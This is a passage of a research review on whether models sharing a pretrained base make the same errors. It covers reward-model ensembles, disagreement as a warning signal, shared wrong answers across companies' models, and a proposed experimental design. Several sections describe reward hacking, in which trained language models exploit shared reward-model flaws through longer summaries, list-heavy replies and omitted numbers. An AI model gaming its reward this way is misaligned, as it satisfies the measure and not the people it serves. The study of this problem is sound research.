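Choosing the best of 64 summaries with the 3-billion-parameter reward model raised the average score from that model by 2.21. The average rose by 1.96 (89% as much) when other models from the same base scored the summaries, and by 1.68 (76%) when models from different bases did. Scores from models with the same base therefore somewhat overstate the improvement, and those from different bases may do so too, since all these models learned from the same human preferences.

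Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against one reward model, then compared how different reward models ranked its summaries. Rank correlations fell as training moved the language model further from its starting behaviour, especially between reward models built on different base models.

### What different bases add to an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues next chose the answer with the highest average score across several reward models. They used a larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same preferences, to judge whether this answer was better than one from the original language model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it was, when the answer was chosen from 64 candidates for each summary and 32 for each reply.

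| Task and size of reward model | One reward model | Several, same base | Several, different bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

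Ensembles with different bases did best in every row. Ensembles with a shared base improved on a single model by about 40% as much on Reddit summaries and 50% to 70% as much on assistant replies. Similarly, ensembles of image classifiers built from several pretrained models were more accurate than those built from one.

The judge may make some of the same mistakes as the reward models because it was trained on the same preferences, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, to compare answers. Single reward models scored significantly lower than ensembles on both tasks. Ensembles with different pretrained bases scored significantly higher than ensembles with a shared base on Reddit summaries, but the difference on assistant replies was not significant.

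The choice of base can matter much more when a language model trains against the scores. This training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a weaker penalty leaves more room for reward hacking. With the smallest reward models on assistant replies, halving the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 had these effects on the larger model's average score:

| Source of the reward | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.025 |
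|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of several, same base | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of several, different bases | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three language models got worse with the weaker penalty, even as training raised their rewards. Different bases prevented most of the collapse, while a shared base prevented very little. But nothing collapsed at these penalties with 3-billion-parameter reward models, and the scores at a penalty of 0.025 were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. The collapse seems to have depended heavily on the quality of the individual reward models.

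### Mistakes that survived a change of base

Even ensembles with different bases rewarded some bad habits. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five, found by training language models against the 770-million-parameter reward models:

- Assistant replies increasingly took the form of lists. About half the replies were lists after training against the ensemble, compared with roughly 8% of the replies that people had compared.
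- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled in length.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers.

For the news task, ensembles of either kind barely improved on single models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that when the only goal is factual consistency, every reward model can learn to favour short summaries, because they have fewer opportunities to include errors.

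Some of these habits probably came from the preference data. People had slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more, and training exaggerated both tendencies. A reward model could learn these preferences whatever base model it started from. Lists are harder to explain this way, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies. The base models also had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same collection of web text, so the experiment can't show which shared factor was responsible.

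Eisenstein and colleagues' general explanation is that reward models tend to disagree about answers near the line between good and bad, but far from the training data they may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. The ship classifier can fail this way too. Every run relearns the main feature direction, so every run gives an extreme score to an image with an extreme value along it.

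### Disagreement as a warning

If reward models disagree most where they are wrong, developers could use their disagreement to spot unreliable scores. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with ensembles built from a single base model. They gave each member a new, randomly initialised head and fine-tuned the whole network to judge summaries, ignoring a random half of the comparisons for each member and doubling the weight of the rest.

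They tried using disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label. From every 16 candidates, they picked the one on which the members disagreed most, until they had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on these comparisons were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen ones.

Disagreement between ensemble members could have failed to predict error simply because people's preferences are noisy. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them calculate each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best, so disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the error rankings. Giving the members different data raised the correlation slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

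Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained base. They say that staying close to the base makes fine-tuning efficient but limits variety. Their explanation remained a conjecture because they had no ensemble with different bases. The correlation also rose with ensemble size, from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that different bases give more variety, but their list of shared behaviours suggests that disagreement would still miss some errors.

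A newer experiment seems to show much more variety among models fine-tuned from one base. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from Google's small language model Gemma-2B-IT, using the same data and settings. The ten models gave very different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

Reward models can give the same answer very different scores and still agree about which answers are better. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. If one model scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 4 and 3, both predict the same preference. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to their training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero, so that scores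 from different models are comparable.

Banerjee and colleagues make training more cautious by penalising a language model more for changing its behaviour where the reward models' scores vary more. In a simulated choice between three answers, ordinary optimisation did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a version that took the variance into account. In their language-model experiments, the cautious method gave more consistent results across repeated training runs.

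The simulation and the accompanying theory assume that each reward estimate equals the true reward plus random noise that is independent for each answer, so the reward models share no systematic errors. When every reward model overrates long summaries, their scores can be close together and still too high, so a penalty based on variance would do little to stop the summaries from getting longer.

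## Errors shared by language models with different bases

The separately pretrained BERT models differed from one another only in their random seeds, as did the T5 models. Language models from different companies differ far more, in their pretraining text, size, architecture and later training. Yet they often give the same wrong answers, which should be rare if most shared mistakes came from a shared base. Only the overlap in errors beyond what unrelated models show can be attributed to a common base.

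### Company, architecture and accuracy

The 60% rate of matching wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found on four-option questions comes from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Its 71 models came from 15 companies, so most pairs had different developers. The researchers used a regression to estimate how this rate varies with the features of a pair, both on HELM and among 349 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard:

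| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for an average pair with nothing in common | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not known |
| Difference in size one standard deviation larger | −0.022 | not known |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 |

More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, this agreement rose about six times as much with accuracy as with sharing a company. Some of the rise with accuracy may come from the kinds of question that strong models still get wrong. But this rise also appeared when Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers among all the questions that at least one model got wrong. By that measure, higher accuracy added 0.022 on Hugging Face and 0.080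 on HELM, while sharing an architecture added 0.077 on Hugging Face.

None of these features is the same as sharing a base. "Architecture" here means the software class that runs the model, and the class for Meta's Llama also runs Falcon3 and a DeepSeek model, which other developers pretrained. Many other pairs of models in the same class do share a base, such as the community versions of Qwen2.5-14B. The 0.076 is therefore an average over pairs with and without a shared base, and the effect of sharing one is probably larger. Models fine-tuned from the same base are also usually the same size, so some of the effect of sharing a base will be attributed to size.

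Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which appears to build on Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same wrong answer as that model on 97% of the questions both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the figure was 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two. If some companies don't disclose which base they used, some pairs counted as having different bases may actually share one, which would make models with different bases seem more alike than they are.

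Shared errors also make a model less reliable for checking models from other companies. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers in place of the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was sometimes much larger for models from the grading model's own company, but it also occurred for other companies' models.

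They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore didn't make the firms' decisions independent, though the 20% isn't an error rate, because some of those applicants may have been poor candidates.

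### When both errors contain the same number

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

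This correlation is hard to interpret because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters' predictions are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, and vary by the same amount. Then

error correlation = variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

If half the events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04, and two forecasters with nothing in common would still have an error correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this problem.

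Kim and colleagues' own test on job applications has a similar weakness. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well applicants fitted jobs, and subtracted a human's rating from each score to get the model's error. Errors from different companies' models had a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company added only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. But an odd human rating would have raised or lowered both models' errors together.

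### Repeated runs of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that bet on answers in a simulated market. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Outside the market, the researchers also ran four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4) several times each. The error correlation was 0.679 between runs of the same model and 0.396 between different models.

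To show how much information a group adds, they convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

By this formula, ten runs of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten different models, given the correlation between them, are equivalent to about 2.2. Using different models helps, but most of the benefit of ten independent forecasters is still lost.

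The gap between 0.679 and 0.396 doesn't measure the effect of a shared base. Repeated runs of one model have identical weights, so their answers differ only because of random sampling, whereas fine-tuned variants would also have different weights. The correlation between runs also depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. For Llama, the correlation fell from 0.845 at temperature 0.3 to 0.536 at temperature 1.

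Random sampling lowers the correlation between different models too. Suppose each model has a fixed chance of getting each question wrong, and every run is an independent draw. The correlation between two models' underlying chances is then

correlation between the models / √(model 1's correlation with itself × model 2's correlation with itself)

With the average figures, this ratio is 0.396/0.679, or about 0.58. Two runs of one model would score 1 on the same scale. Two models fine-tuned from one base would probably score between these values, but the experiment can't show where.

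Instructions can also make one model's errors more varied. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the 0.40 they got with different models.

### What preference training changes

Developers usually train a pretrained language model on example answers first, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimization, a common method for the second stage, makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. Begin and colleagues compared error correlations before and after this stage:

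| Model | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.559 | 0.799 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.465 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, trained at Princeton | 0.180 | 0.637 |

The correlation rose in all three cases. The Princeton result is the least reliable, because that model was 54.3% accurate before preference training, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

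The correlations that Begin and colleagues report are between runs of the same model, so they do not establish the paper's conclusion that preference training pushes models towards a shared set of answers. If preference training makes a model more certain of its first choice, its runs will repeat the same errors more often, even if the model becomes no more similar to other models. Lowering Llama's temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 had a similar effect without any training, raising the correlation between its runs from 0.648 to 0.845. To show that preference training makes different models converge, researchers would need to compare the models with one another before and after that training.

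There is some evidence that later training can make separate models fail in similar ways. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on the outputs of the same stronger model share more weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

### Do models that write alike fail alike?

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether similarities in models' ordinary writing predict shared mistakes on other tasks. They had each of 38 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each.

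They measured similarity in two ways. One compared the meaning of the responses. The other used file compression, which saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together:

distance = (compressed size of both together − smaller separate size) / larger separate size

If two texts compress to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.5. Two texts can seem similar just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each text, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts didn't predict.

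Their score for shared mistakes is based on how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. They correct this for the two models' error rates and for how often the other 36 models' wrong answers match on the same questions. The second correction is useful because even models with little else in common can give the same plausible wrong answer.

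Pairs of models with a greater compression distance shared fewer mistakes, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning had almost no relation to shared mistakes after controlling for accuracy alone. Two models whose answers differ in meaning can therefore still be likely to share mistakes.

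The relation is weak, however. The correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rankings that remains after the controls, and the relation was statistically significant on only four of the individual benchmarks. It also depends on the correction for character frequencies. When only accuracy was controlled for, models that were further apart shared slightly more mistakes.

Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than the baseline predicts, though the corrected score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model could explain some of the remaining excess. These results also don't show how much of the overlap comes from the base model, because later training can change a model's writing too.

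### The Munich Re study

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fine-tuned eight pretrained image models separately on each of four tasks, including recognising clothing and classifying satellite images. They did the same with eight language models and four text tasks. Two of the three researchers work at Munich Re, a reinsurer that has reason to worry about many customers' systems failing at once.

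For each task, they listed the average error rates of the eight models, one per base. They then calculated the correlation between the lists for different tasks. Suppose three bases have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on satellite images, and 15%, 25% and 35% on clothing. The correlation is 1 because the bases rank in the same order on both tasks, with the same gaps between them.

Li and colleagues found that error rates on the image tasks rose and fell together as the base changed. For example, models built on VGG16 or VGG19 made fewer errors on every dataset than those built on ResNet50 or ResNet101. Error rates on three of the text tasks also followed similar patterns, but those for sorting news articles by topic were less consistent with the others. This suggests that a weak base can hurt performance on many tasks at once.

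This analysis can't show whether two models fail on the same input, because the clothing test contains no satellite images and the correlation would be the same whichever images each model got wrong. It also doesn't compare pairs of models that share a base with pairs that don't. The correlations between tasks are themselves rough estimates, because there are only eight bases and the training sets are small.

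Another experiment in the same paper did compare errors on the same inputs. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the eight language models on one set of financial news sentences and found widespread correlations between their errors. They attribute these to the models' similar architectures, but the shared fine-tuning data and the difficulty of some sentences could also be responsible. The models' accuracies weren't matched either. The experiment kept the fine-tuning data fixed and varied the base, as a clean test should, but no two models shared a base.

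### What a clean test needs

To measure the effect of a shared base, researchers would need to keep everything else the same. They could do this in four steps:

1. Pretrain several base models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds.
2. Fine-tune each base several times on the same data with the same settings, varying the random seed between runs.
3. Test every model on the same labelled ID and OOD inputs, taking its most likely answer each time to avoid sampling noise.
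4. Compare the joint failure rates of same-base and different-base pairs whose models are equally accurate on those inputs.

The 25 separately pretrained BERT models come close to this design, though the published comparison gives agreement instead of joint failure rates.

Comparisons between same-base and different-base pairs need to match models on accuracy, even if every base has the same number of models. Suppose models from one base have a 20% error rate, models from another have a 40% error rate, and all their errors are independent. Pairs from the first base fail together on 4% of inputs and pairs from the second on 16%, for an average of 10%. Pairs with one model from each base fail together on 8%. The same-base pairs share more errors on average, even though sharing a base has no effect.

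When models have the same accuracy, comparing how often pairs fail together shows how much of the overlap depends on a shared base. Suppose every model is wrong on 30% of OOD inputs, and two models fail together on 18% when they share a base and 15% when they don't. Independent errors would give 9%. Pairs with a shared base are therefore 9 points above the independent rate, and 3 of those points disappear when the bases differ, so a third of the excess comes from sharing a base. The other 6 points come from factors common to both kinds of pair, such as the fine-tuning data, the pretraining data and hard inputs. Repeating the calculation on ID inputs would show whether the base matters more on unfamiliar data.

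Bases that differ only in pretraining seed still learn from the same text, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when the pretraining data differ. A developer choosing between companies' models would also want to know this. Researchers could test it by pretraining a second group of bases on different text, with the same architecture and fine-tuning.

The test also needs many bases. Ten bases with five fine-tuning runs each give 50 models and 1,225 pairs, but one unusual base would affect hundreds of those pairs. Tieman and Markou dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs to estimate their margin of error. Researchers running this test would need to resample whole bases.
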